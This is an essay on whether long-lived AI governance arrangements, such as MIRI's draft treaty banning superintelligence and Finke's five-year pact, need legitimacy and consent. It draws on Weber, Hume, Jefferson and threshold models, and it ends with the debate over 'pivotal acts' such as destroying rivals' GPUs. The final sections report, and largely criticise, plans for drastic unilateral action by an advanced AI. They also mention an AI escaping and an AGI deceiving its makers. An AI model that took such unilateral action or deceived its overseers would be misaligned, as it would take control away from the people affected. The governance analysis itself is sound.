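# Legitimacy as a condition for AI arrangements meant to last generations

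## What legitimacy means and which AI arrangements would need it

Social scientists mostly use "legitimacy" to mean the belief, among people subject to a rule or ruler, that it has a right to their obedience. The concept comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because some researchers and campaigners want governments to impose a decades-long ban on building superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at every kind of mental work. Such a ban would outlast the politicians who signed it, and it would work only if inspectors kept inspecting, governments stayed in the agreement, and engineers avoided forbidden work. Others who also fear a catastrophe from superintelligence hope for one decisive step, after which nobody would need to enforce anything. People disagree about how much either sort of plan needs the agreement of those it affects.

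### Belief, right and going along

The sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account of legitimacy as belief in *Economy and Society* (1922). He wrote that people may obey rulers out of habit, self-interest or personal attachment, but that these motives are too unreliable to sustain an order by themselves, and that normally people also believe the order is legitimate. They may believe this because the order is old, because its leader seems extraordinary, or because its rules came from lawful procedures. Weber was describing these beliefs without judging them morally, so a cruel regime can have legitimacy in his sense, and a just institution can lack it if people distrust its founders.

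Philosophers more often ask whether a ruler really has the right to rule, which is the question of normative legitimacy. John Locke thought this right could come only from the consent of the governed, while other philosophers base it on fair procedures or good results. An agency that was saving humanity from extinction might have a strong moral claim to obedience even if much of the world regarded it as a cartel of two great powers. It would then have normative legitimacy but very little legitimacy in Weber's sense.

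Consent is agreement to a rule, given directly or through representatives. It often accompanies legitimacy, but either can exist without the other. A taxpayer may accept the tax office's authority to collect a tax she voted against, and a government may sign a treaty under pressure while thinking it unjust. Acquiescence means going along for lack of an alternative. Fear is narrower and means complying because one expects punishment. Weber noted that people may fake loyalty for advantage or submit out of helplessness. These motives are hard to tell apart from the outside, because a quiet population looks much the same whatever its reason for complying.

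### Whose acceptance could matter

Several groups can damage a long-lived AI ban, each in different ways. The people who enforce it (inspectors, customs officers, intelligence analysts, in the worst case soldiers) can stop looking carefully, take bribes or refuse an order. Member governments can defect, by withdrawing or openly refusing to comply, or evade, by cheating while claiming to comply. Governments outside the ban have promised nothing, and they can build their own data centres or take in companies that want to escape the rules.

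Developers and researchers know how to do the banned work, so they can continue it in private or report colleagues who do. The public has little direct contact with any of this, but it elects or tolerates the governments and goes without the products that a ban prevents. Acceptance by one group does not make up for refusal by another, so a ban that voters love could still fail because a few hundred engineers in one country think it absurd.

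### Does the danger end?

Researchers who plan for advanced AI often speak of an acute risk period, when the technology could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A single act might end that period, if it ends at all. A one-time intervention is an act that the people who carry it out expect to have a lasting effect without further enforcement. The most debated version is the pivotal act, a single large step, usually taken by an advanced AI, meant to end the danger of someone building uncontrolled AI. A standing arrangement is a treaty, agency, ban or monitoring system that must keep operating to have its effect.

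Ending the period for good may itself take an institution that lasts. That is the argument of Stephen Casper, in *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, a post from late 2022 ("TAI" stands for transformative AI). Casper, a researcher at MIT, uses "regime" for whatever set of human or AI institutions controls the technology, and he thinks that the regime needs four properties:

- exclusivity: people who would cause havoc with the technology cannot get in
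- benevolence: the regime tries to secure a good future, and does not chase short-sighted or malign goals
- stability: nobody overthrows it, and it does not decay into something worse
- success at alignment, the technical work of making AI systems do what their makers intend

He adds resilience, the ability to survive disasters, as something very good to have.

Each of these looks hard to him. On exclusivity, he points out that five organisations released rival image generators between April and November 2022, and that the obvious ways to shut out competitors, such as espionage, tend to be difficult or illegal. He lists corruption, internal power grabs and uprisings as threats to stability. The longest-lived continuous government he can find is the Venetian republic, which lasted 1,100 years and changed a good deal in that time.

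Casper's list does not include anyone's acceptance of the regime. Acceptance still seems relevant to two of the items, because outsiders are more likely to stay out, and subjects more likely to stay quiet, when they think the regime is entitled to its position. Force or technology might produce the same result without that belief. Either way, anyone who expects a pivotal act to make legitimacy irrelevant needs to explain who would hold the technology afterward and why they would keep it.

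A commenter on the post doubted that this was an AI problem at all. If new technologies keep making irreversible destruction easier, the commenter argued, humanity needs a general way of governing itself, and work on any single technology mostly delays that need. Even a perfectly successful act against rogue AI would, on this view, only buy time until the next dangerous invention. Casper declined to say which description was right, though he held that many useful measures are specific to AI.

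Casper (2025) later went further in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, rejecting the idea of a critical moment at which humanity either secures its future or loses it. He writes that either one coalition will monopolise powerful AI or the technology will spread, and he expects it to spread, as transformative technologies have before. He compares AI safety to nuclear engineering, where the technical problem is close to solved because reactors reliably make energy and bombs reliably destroy cities, yet the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. He therefore wants the field to focus on government capacity, transparency and accountability, and preparation for disasters.

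One reader of Casper's essay thought "neverending" was plainly wrong. This critic argued that the pivotal period will last a few decades at most, and that afterwards systems much smarter than people will have changed institutions so thoroughly that today's coordination problems are obsolete. Casper replied that expecting a small regime to take over makes it easy to justify harmful acts. The critic answered that no takeover was necessary, since greater intelligence can solve coordination problems honestly. Another reader objected that Casper was setting institutional work against technical work when a good outcome needs both, unless humanity never builds superintelligence. A more sympathetic reader thought the essay's outlook fitted best if survival depends on a fairly long pause in AI research.

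On consent, the gap between these camps is smaller than it looks, because even an arrangement that lasts only a few decades can apply to people who never agreed to it. That is long enough for many changes of government in a democracy and probably for a change of ruler in an autocracy.

### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published the full text of a treaty for a standing arrangement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to hold off superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which they say means "potentially decades". They concede that a pause of about five years might cut the risk substantially,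 but say it might not be enough.

The text's central provision limits training, the computing process that produces an AI model. It measures the size of a training run in arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Parties would ban every run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present, and smaller runs would need no permission. The ceiling was low even in 2025, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly $500,000 of hardware at the time, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility.

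Limits on hardware become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match what 10^24 achieves today, since 3^4.2 is about 100. So the draft also restricts research on more efficient training methods and on other routes to superintelligence, and it lets a technical body revise the thresholds. This is a clear example of a standing arrangement, because it would stop working if left alone for a few years, even if nobody broke a rule.

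An Executive Council governs the agreement by consensus. According to MIRI's *Summary*, its members are "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets the same training limits but gives many more governments a say. It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the danger of superintelligence.

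| | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body | Council of two, which can expand | Conference of all parties with one vote each, plus a 15-member Council (five permanent members of the UN Security Council, ten elected states) |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Consensus of the Council | Majority of the Council |
| Amendments | Consensus of the Council; other parties may only recommend | Any party can block |
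| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, with removal or disabling of AI hardware | Same |
| Force | Last resort, against parties and outsiders | Same |

Under the MIRI text, Washington and Beijing give consent continuously. Each holds a veto, and because inspections need consensus, each can block an inspection of a suspected site on its own soil, though the other may still watch with satellites and spies. Every other member consents only once, when it joins. The two Council members can then amend the main text without its agreement, and it is invited to the review conference every three years but has no vote there. A member may leave only if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it remains a possible target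 after leaving.

Nobody seeks the consent of states that stay out, and those states lose access to AI chips. If credible evidence shows that one of them is pursuing superintelligence, a member may respond with sabotage, seizure of hardware or a military strike, normally after sanctions and diplomacy have failed. Members agree not to treat such action as aggression, but outsiders have not agreed to this. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join willingly once they understand the danger, with security guarantees and access to permitted AI as inducements and economic sanctions in reserve. Governments that think the scheme would lock in the current ranking of powers may be harder to persuade.

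Researchers have no say either, although the text affects them more directly than almost anyone. Each party must penalise forbidden research, and officials may interview people who used to do it and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. But they also in effect rely on researchers seeing the rules as legitimate, without seeking their consent. They write that most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed, so pushing the work outside accepted norms should have a large effect, and that insiders may blow the whistle because they fear superintelligence themselves.

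The public gets no formal role beyond whatever each government allows when it ratifies. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet, and they hope this will change as people and leaders grasp the risk. They also address the worry that tracking chips and scientists would help authoritarians, answering that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. This argument has some force as a case for normative legitimacy, but it gives much less reason to think that people living under the inspections would agree.

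They keep the Council so small because the agreement can adapt faster when fewer parties must agree to a change. The version on the book's site has wider consent but is harder to amend, since one unhappy government can stop any amendment. Its Council can still adjust technical definitions by majority, which reduces the problem. Outsiders and researchers are in about the same position under both texts.

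How much legitimacy matters depends partly on whether the parties can stop each other's AI hardware. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a pact among the NATO states and China. If members collectively held keys to one another's AI hardware, any of them could stop a member that cheated. Without such keys, Finke argues, the great powers would face only minor material pressures and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A government that sees no plausible way out is then more likely to break the rules.

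Finke therefore proposes a five-year term instead of an unlimited one. During that term, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the pact by two years or end it. Any member could also leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Under this scheme, governments would have to renew their consent at a known date. Its weakness, which Finke acknowledges for fixed terms in general, is that developers who expect the limits to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race.

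### Public buy-in, and what exists now

Scher and colleagues present their draft as one way of carrying out the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, launched in late 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and there is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). About 68,000 people had signed, according to *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a study of AI and legal personality.

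The second condition, public agreement, makes the Statement unusual. Scher and colleagues do not include it in their suggested conditions for lifting the limits they propose. They list a long record of success in alignment research, expert consensus, controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project, and they let leaders add problems such as unemployment. The types of condition that Finke grades also leave out public agreement.

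But the signatories require public buy-in only for ending the ban. Under their wording, governments could impose the ban without asking anyone and keep it for as long as the public stayed unconvinced. That is defensible if one thinks, as Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute does, that AI companies are the ones who never asked humanity for permission. The institute released a poll of Americans alongside the Statement to support this point. The Statement doesn't specify which public counts, who would measure its agreement, or whether resigned acceptance would be enough.

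None of these proposals is in force. Finke writes that work towards an international agreement is still at a very early stage. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said they favoured slower development but worried about whether such an agreement was feasible. Frontier safety policies do exist, in which AI companies restrict their own work according to what their models can do. A company consents to such a policy directly, whereas the MIRI draft would not require its direct consent. But the policy governs only the company's own conduct, and the company can rewrite it.

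## Theory: why the need for consent grows with time

The argument that a decades-long AI ban would need consent has four parts. Small risks of failure add up over the years, somebody has to keep paying for enforcement, the enforcers have to be willing to obey, and people born later never agreed to the ban. Most of this thinking is much older than AI, and some parts are considerably stronger than others.

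### Small risks add up

To last T years, a standing arrangement must survive each of them. Suppose its hazard rate, the chance that it fails in the next year if it has survived so far, is a constant h. It then survives one year with probability 1 − h and T years with probability (1 − h)^T.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
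| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A treaty with a 1% chance of collapsing each year is more likely than not to collapse within a century, though it would look solid to the diplomats who signed it, most of whom would retire before it failed. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, the annual risk would have to be about 0.1%.

Now compare a one-time intervention that has a 10% chance of failing and otherwise works for good. The treaty with the 1% hazard is the safer choice for about the first ten and a half years, since 0.99^10.5 is roughly 0.9, and the riskier one after that. (This assumes that both failures would be equally bad, which is generous to the single act if a botched attempt could start a war.)

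The weak point of this argument is its assumption of a constant hazard. Hazards can fall with age, for instance because officials learn their jobs and governments get used to the rules. If an arrangement's hazard is 5% in its first year, half of 5% in its second, a third of 5% in its third, and so on, it has about a 77% chance of lasting a century, against 0.6% if the hazard had stayed at 5%. If the hazard instead starts at 5% and halves every ten years, the arrangement has about a 47% chance of never failing.

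But the hazard measured in historical data can fall even when no treaty becomes safer. If half of all treaties have a constant 10% chance of failing each year and the other half have a constant 1% chance, 5.5% of them fail in the first year. Twenty years later, most of the fragile ones have gone, and only about 2.2% of the survivors fail in the next year. Someone drafting a new treaty doesn't know which kind it will be, so the measured lifespans of regimes and constitutions are only a rough guide to its prospects. Hazards can also rise. Better algorithms would keep weakening the training limits in the MIRI draft, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters.

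The collapse of a ban need not lead to disaster either. If governments could rebuild the ban in time in four cases out of five, a 5% hazard of collapse would mean a 1% hazard of disaster.

In this arithmetic, consent matters only if it affects the annual hazard. A hated arrangement with a hazard of 0.1% would probably outlast a popular one with a hazard of 1%. But an arrangement needs a very low hazard to last for generations, so even a small increase matters. If resentment raises the hazard from 0.1% to 0.6%, hardly anyone will notice in a given year, but the chance of lasting a century drops from 90% to 55%. Whether resentment does raise the hazard depends on how enforcement works.

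### Paying for enforcement every year

Someone tempted to break a rule can weigh the gain against the risk. Let g be the gain from cheating, p the chance of detection, F the penalty, and v the weight of any felt obligation to obey, all in the same units. An actor complies if

g ≤ pF + v

Suppose the gain from breaking the ban is 100 and the penalty is 500. If the actor feels no obligation to comply, the chance of detection must be at least 20% to deter the actor. If the actor feels an obligation worth 60, 8% is enough. Inspectors who check sites at random would then need to visit about one site in twelve instead of one in five, for as long as the ban lasts. Felt obligation can also be negative. A government that sees the rules as a way to keep it in second place might enjoy breaking them, and if that enjoyment is worth 50, the required chance of detection rises to 30%.

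The inequality also implies that legitimacy helps less as temptation grows. At a gain of 400, a felt obligation of 60 lowers the required detection only from 80% to 68%. At a gain of 1,000, even certain detection isn't enough unless the felt obligation is worth at least 500. This is a serious problem for a ban on superintelligence, which some governments and companies may regard as the most valuable thing anyone could build. But anyone who thinks superintelligence would kill its makers and everyone else has nothing to gain from cheating. Persuading people of the danger therefore lowers g, whatever they think of the agency in charge. This may do more for such a ban than making the agency respectable.

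This formula fits evasion better than defection. A government that openly withdraws hides nothing, so p is 1, and the question is whether the other parties would impose the penalty. Finke expects great powers to face only minor material pressures, which would make F small for the countries that matter most.

People's sense of obligation may depend on what everyone else is doing. The political scientist Margaret Levi argued this about taxes in *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), where she coined the term quasi-voluntary compliance. Taxpayers choose to pay, but their compliance is only "quasi" voluntary because the state punishes those it catches not paying. They continue to choose to pay only while they believe the government is keeping its side of the bargain and other taxpayers are paying too.

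Such compliance could unravel if too many people cheat. Suppose the gain from cheating is still 100 and the penalty 500, the agency catches 10% of cheats, and felt obligation equals 60 times the share of others who comply. An actor then complies only if that share is at least 83%. Compliance sustains itself above this level, but below it each new cheat gives the rest another reason to cheat, and the agency can be sure of stopping the slide only by doubling its detection rate to 20%. In Levi's account, punishment therefore both deters people who would like to cheat and reassures everyone else that they aren't fools for complying.

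Consent without that reassurance can be fragile. Anthropic, a leading AI company, had voluntarily pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge in a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets limits on its own work. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic faced no formal penalty for changing the policy and had no assurance that rivals would pause too, so its own sense of obligation was nearly its only reason to keep the pledge. Consent to a rule is rarely more direct than this, although the example involves only one company editing its own rules, which is much easier than amending a treaty.

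### Who makes the enforcers obey?

The argument so far assumes that an agency can choose the detection rate and the penalty. In practice, both depend on the people who inspect and punish, and those people can also disobey.

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have nothing to support them except opinion, because the governed always outnumber them. He applied this even to military despots. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". Hume thought fear alone could not keep a tyrant in power, because one man's own strength reaches only a short distance. Any power beyond that depends on what people think, or on what they suppose others think.

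This argument supports a weaker conclusion than it may seem to. Hume distinguishes an opinion of right, the belief that the ruler is entitled to power, from an opinion of interest, the belief that the present government is advantageous and at least as good as any other that people could easily set up. Only the opinion of right is legitimacy in Weber's sense. Hume says that an opinion of interest gives a government great security when it prevails among "those who have the force in their hands", so a ruler might be secure enough with guards who merely think the arrangement suits them. He adds that private rewards can't establish authority in the first place, since nobody expects favours from a man with no power to grant them. Applied to an AI ban, his reasoning implies that the inspectors need some reason to do their work properly, but not that they, let alone the public, must think the ban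 just. And if machines could do the guarding, the argument would lose its main premise, that rulers depend on human guards.

Opinion also limits which orders people will follow. Elsewhere Hume observes that the sultan could take any individual's life and fortune but could not impose a new tax, whereas a French king could tax as he pleased but would have found it dangerous to attack individuals. An AI agency's staff might likewise be willing to count chips but object to tracking retired scientists.

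In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast models a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. The groups can remove him only if they resist together. A group that resists alone fails and is worse off for trying, so the ruler can rob one group and keep the other's support by sharing the proceeds. Joint resistance is hard partly because the groups disagree about what counts as an abuse. An agreed written limit helps because each group can then expect the other to react to the same violation.

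Weingast's model gives a reason to settle an international AI agency's powers with the people who will live under them. If members agree on what inspectors may do, they can act together when inspectors exceed those limits. A great power that planned to abuse the agency might therefore prefer vague rules, so the model doesn't imply that rulers always benefit from consent.

### Hidden dissent and sudden collapse

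If rulers depend on what people think others believe, they can survive for a long time because people misjudge each other's views. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argues that people who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. In his theory of revolution, a government can therefore seem unshakeable until a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly bigger and support crumbles. Later in 1989, communist governments fell across eastern Europe, surprising both their leaders and the people who overthrew them.

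In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how small the trivial event could be. He gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join a riot before that person does. In his example, 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still gets broken, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot stops there. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although the two crowds are almost identical.

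The result doesn't depend on such a neat row of thresholds. At each step, the people who riot are those whose thresholds are no higher than the share already rioting, and the calculation repeats until that share stops changing. Granovetter also considers thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, about four people out of 100 end up rioting, but if it is 13, everyone does.

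The same model could describe inspectors deciding whether to stop inspecting, or governments deciding whether to leave a treaty. Almost everyone in an inspectorate might think the ban is pointless but still work carefully because nobody wants to be among the first to slack off. Its records would look the same as those of an inspectorate whose staff believed in the ban.

Private conversation can change the outcome. In Granovetter's second crowd, two people have a threshold of 2. If they find each other and agree to act together, each sees two others rioting, the window-breaker and the other person, and the riot spreads to all 100. Hume noticed that usurpers try to prevent such conversations. He wrote in *Of the Original Contract* that the people who carry out a usurper's orders may all want him gone, but "their ignorance of each other's intention keeps them in awe".

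Threshold models can explain why unpopular regimes last, though they are often cited to show that such regimes are fragile. Ninety-nine people who would each join a riot may never riot if nobody starts one. An imposed AI ban could therefore have a high or low risk of collapse, and its managers would have trouble finding out which, since the people they asked would have reason to lie. Real support removes much of this uncertainty, because someone who wants the ban to continue won't join a revolt against it however many others do. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can measure hidden dissent before a collapse, and after any collapse one can say it was there.

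### People born later never agreed

An arrangement that lasts for generations will eventually apply mostly to people who had no part in making it. Thomas Jefferson argued in a September 1789 letter to James Madison that this made permanent laws invalid.

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson started from the claim that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it but may not burden it for those who come after. He argued that a society's rights are the sum of its members' rights and that the dead have none, so a generation can bind itself only while most of its adults are alive. He used a French table of ages at death to calculate how long that is. Of the people over 21 at any moment, half would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution, law and public debt should expire after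 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is "an act of force and not of right". The term would be longer with modern lifespans, but a ban meant to last several decades could still outlive it. Jefferson held the same view 35 years later, when he told the English reformer John Cartwright that a new majority may change its predecessors' laws and institutions as it likes.

Jefferson anticipated the objection that a later generation can simply repeal a law it dislikes. He replied that repeal is much harder than letting a law lapse, because the people can't easily assemble, their representation is unequal and sometimes corrupt, and factions can block any proposal. A similar difference separates the MIRI draft, which continues until somebody changes it, from Finke's five-year pact, which ends unless the parties extend it.

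Madison answered in February 1790 that he liked the principle as a restraint on the living but thought it would work badly in practice. In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he warned that a constitution that kept expiring would never acquire the respect people give to old institutions, and that each renewal would encourage new factions and risk an interval with no government. He added that if property laws lapsed too, property would lose value as the expiry date approached. Developers who waited for an AI pact to expire, as Finke fears, would cause a similar problem.

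Madison also argued that the living owe something to the dead, because they inherit improvements and should honour the obligations that come with them. Some debts serve the unborn as well as the living, such as those a country takes on to repel a conquest, whose evils would last for many generations. Others may even be mainly for the benefit of posterity, and he thought the United States' own debt was perhaps one of these. This seems to be the best available defence of a long AI ban against Jefferson's argument. If the ban prevents extinction, later generations owe it their existence, and its burden may be small in comparison. But Madison required that their burdens not exceed the benefits, and a ban that continued long after researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely might fail that test.

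For ordinary laws, Madison relied on tacit assent, the idea that people agree to established rules if they don't openly object. Without it, he argued, even majority rule would not bind anyone who came of age after its adoption. Hume had attacked this idea four decades earlier. He argued that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages isn't really free to leave his country, so staying doesn't show consent. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. The comparison would fit a worldwide AI ban better than any eighteenth-century kingdom, since there would be nowhere to move to.

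Hume has the better of this, I think most readers would agree, as far as the word "consent" goes. 

Silence from people who cannot leave is acquiescence, and Madison needed it to be more than that.

None of this proves that later generations will disobey. Jefferson was writing about normative legitimacy, and Hume thought that belief in a ruler's right usually grows with time. Nearly every government he knew of began in conquest or usurpation. At first people obeyed from fear and necessity while the new prince watched for revolts, but they eventually regarded his family as their lawful rulers because it had held power for so long. On this account, an AI ban could start without consent and acquire legitimacy later, and its hazard would fall with age. But it would first have to survive the early years, and its subjects might have more and more reason to cheat as the technology improved.

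### When a single act avoids these problems

A one-time intervention is an exception to this argument only if it meets three strict conditions. Its effect must last without upkeep, so that it risks failure only once. Nobody afterwards can be both willing and able to undo it, because otherwise someone must guard it, pay the guards and make sure they obey. It must also work whether or not later generations cooperate.

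Destroying the world's advanced chip factories would not meet these conditions, since people would still know how to build new ones. Repeating the destruction every ten years, with a 10% chance of failure each time, would carry about the same risk as a standing arrangement with a 1% annual hazard. An act that left one group in charge of a powerful AI, with the job of stopping rivals, would also need upkeep.

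When an act does meet the conditions, its planners need only a small team's cooperation for a short time, so they might regard everyone else's consent as unnecessary. Jefferson's complaint would still apply to them, and more strongly than it does to a treaty, because later generations can repeal a treaty with some effort but can't undo an irreversible act.

### Do regimes need legitimacy at all?

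Some political scientists doubt that legitimacy explains much about why regimes survive. Przeworski argues in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* that losing legitimacy is not enough to bring down an authoritarian government, because the ruling group must also split openly. He imagines a member of that group deciding whether to join a move for reform. The move succeeds if enough others join, but if too few do, those who joined can expect severe punishment. Staying loyal is also dangerous if the reformers win. Everyone therefore looks for signs of what the rest will do, such as the approaching death of the regime's founder, an economic crisis or foreign pressure. Przeworski counts lost legitimacy as one of these signs, but only when people show it through mass unrest or mass non-compliance rather than keeping their disgust private.

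In later work, including *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Przeworski argued that people will put up with a government they despise if they have no other to choose, and that the threat to such a government is an organised alternative. He also explains obedience in democracies without appealing to legitimacy. In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), he argues that election losers comply because they expect more from staying in the system, where they may win next time, than from rebelling.

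An AI ban would be less secure than his account of dictatorships might suggest. Dictators are safe while their opponents can't coordinate, but a single government or company with enough chips could break a ban alone. The alternative to a ban is also already organised, in the form of an industry that wants to build the technology. His account of democracy gives planners a self-interested reason to offer votes and renewal dates, because a country that expects to be on the losing side of a ban forever can't wait for another chance to win, as the losers of an election can.

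The political theorist Xavier Marquez raises a more basic objection. In *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy* (2012), he argues that when social scientists say legitimacy keeps an order stable, they obscure several different and often inconsistent explanations of why people obey. He would drop the concept from explanatory work and study the particular mechanisms directly.

Some scholars would keep the concept of legitimacy. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, treats legitimation as one of three supports of autocracy, next to repression and co-optation (winning over people who could otherwise cause trouble), and describes how the three can reinforce each other. This is a framework for research, so it can't settle the dispute alone. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham defends a richer concept than Weber's. He argues that legitimacy is more than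 belief or acquiescence because it has a normative structure that any explanation must take into account. Researchers can ask, for example, whether a government keeps to rules that its subjects accept, which is easier to check than what those subjects privately believe.

Marquez's criticism does apply to the v in the compliance inequality, because v could stand for respect for the law, loyalty to colleagues, habit, or confidence that others are complying, and each would respond to different policies. An inspector who works carefully out of professional pride may not care who voted for the treaty. A government that complies only because its rivals do will want to see the inspection reports.

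## The argument over unilateral acts to end AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defined "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, an online reference site. The post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* dates the term's spread to 2020 and especially 2021, when MIRI released a series of conversations about AI risk. Most people seem to have picked the term up from context without reading the definition, which covers only actions that will still make a large positive difference in a billion years. By that standard, a campaign that persuaded a fifth of AI developers every year wouldn't count. A ten-year delay wouldn't count either, unless people used the time to end the danger.

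Yudkowsky's usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he argued that no mild act would work, because an AI too weak to be dangerous would also be too weak to stop a rival from building a dangerous one a year later. If people could stop the rivals without AI, he argued, they could do so today. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes this argument and agrees with it, but takes it as a reason for no single group to attempt such an act.

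People who defend pivotal acts mostly doubt that governments could agree on anything in time. Rob Bensinger of MIRI made this case in the discussion under Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He pointed out that Go programs went from losing to human professionals to beating all of them in less than a year. He expected AI to overtake human scientists about as fast, or in five years with luck. Most hopes for governance seemed to him to need about fifty years, because governments would have to live through some disasters, respond badly, notice their mistakes, and correct them.

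A commenter who favoured an international agreement replied that arms control can move much faster than that. Britain proposed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1968 and governments signed it in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. These cases show how quickly governments can sign a treaty once they want one, but Bensinger was mostly worried about how long they would take to want it. By the commenter's own account, the ideas behind the 1972 nuclear agreements dated from around 1960, about twelve years earlier.

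### Critch's case against planning one

Critch had argued against the idea two months earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022). The piece sets out an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. Critch had heard this argument from dozens of people, some joking and at least a dozen serious.

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully with human values.
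2. If the first group to build AGI makes it safe but allows other projects to continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware.

Critch accepts the first step, and he accepts the second if "the group allows" is changed to "the world allows", which makes stopping the other projects everybody's job. He thinks the third step doesn't follow. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities on the way to AGI, and it can show them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible or harmless. Those outsiders can help to regulate the technology, so the company never has to do everything itself at the last minute.

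Critch also thinks that a company does harm merely by intending such an act, years before it could carry one out. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other organisations would stop wanting to work with the company. As staff came and went, they would also start to distrust each other, because a new colleague with ordinary outside opinions might seem likely to betray the plan. In his second post, Critch adds that the chief executive should worry too, because an employee willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good might violate this company's and leave with its AI.

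If the company obtained a powerful AI, its staff would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves, and might act rashly. Once competitors heard about the plan, perhaps from people who had changed jobs, they would fear for their property and even their physical safety. They would also see AI development as a winner-take-all contest and take more risks to win it.

All of this is prediction, and Critch offers no cases to support it. He could hardly have found any, because he believed the successful companies of the time (he names OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic) had no such plans.

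*Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* examines the claim about racing through a game between two equally capable developers who each decide whether to race. The post's author admits to not having checked the results carefully. In the game, racing causes a catastrophe with probability p, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to both developers. Building the first friendly AI is worth u₁, and seeing the other side build it is worth a smaller amount, u₂. If neither races, both get 0.

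Suppose that p = 20%, u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0.5, and that one developer is already racing. If whoever finishes first will shut the other down, only one AI will ever matter, and the risk is 20% whether or not a second developer joins. Joining gives the second developer an even chance of finishing first, so it races, because racing is worth 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.4 to it and staying out is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. If neither can shut the other down, a second project adds its own 20% risk, and the chance that both are safe falls to 64%. Racing is then worth only 0.64 × 0.75 − 0.36 = 0.12, so the second developer does better by staying out, which is still worth 0.2.

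So a credible plan for a pivotal act can add a second racer, as Critch feared. But with these numbers the chance of catastrophe is 20% with either one racer or two. The race raises that chance only if the racers cut corners to win, which Critch expects but a game with a fixed p leaves out.

In his first post, Critch argues that humanity should have some means of quickly shutting down hardware if an AI escapes or a country develops one recklessly, because the cruder alternatives would do much wider damage. But he thinks AGI companies should not be the ones planning to build those means. Such plans would cause fear and racing, and an AGI that prescribed or carried out the shutdown might be deceiving its makers.

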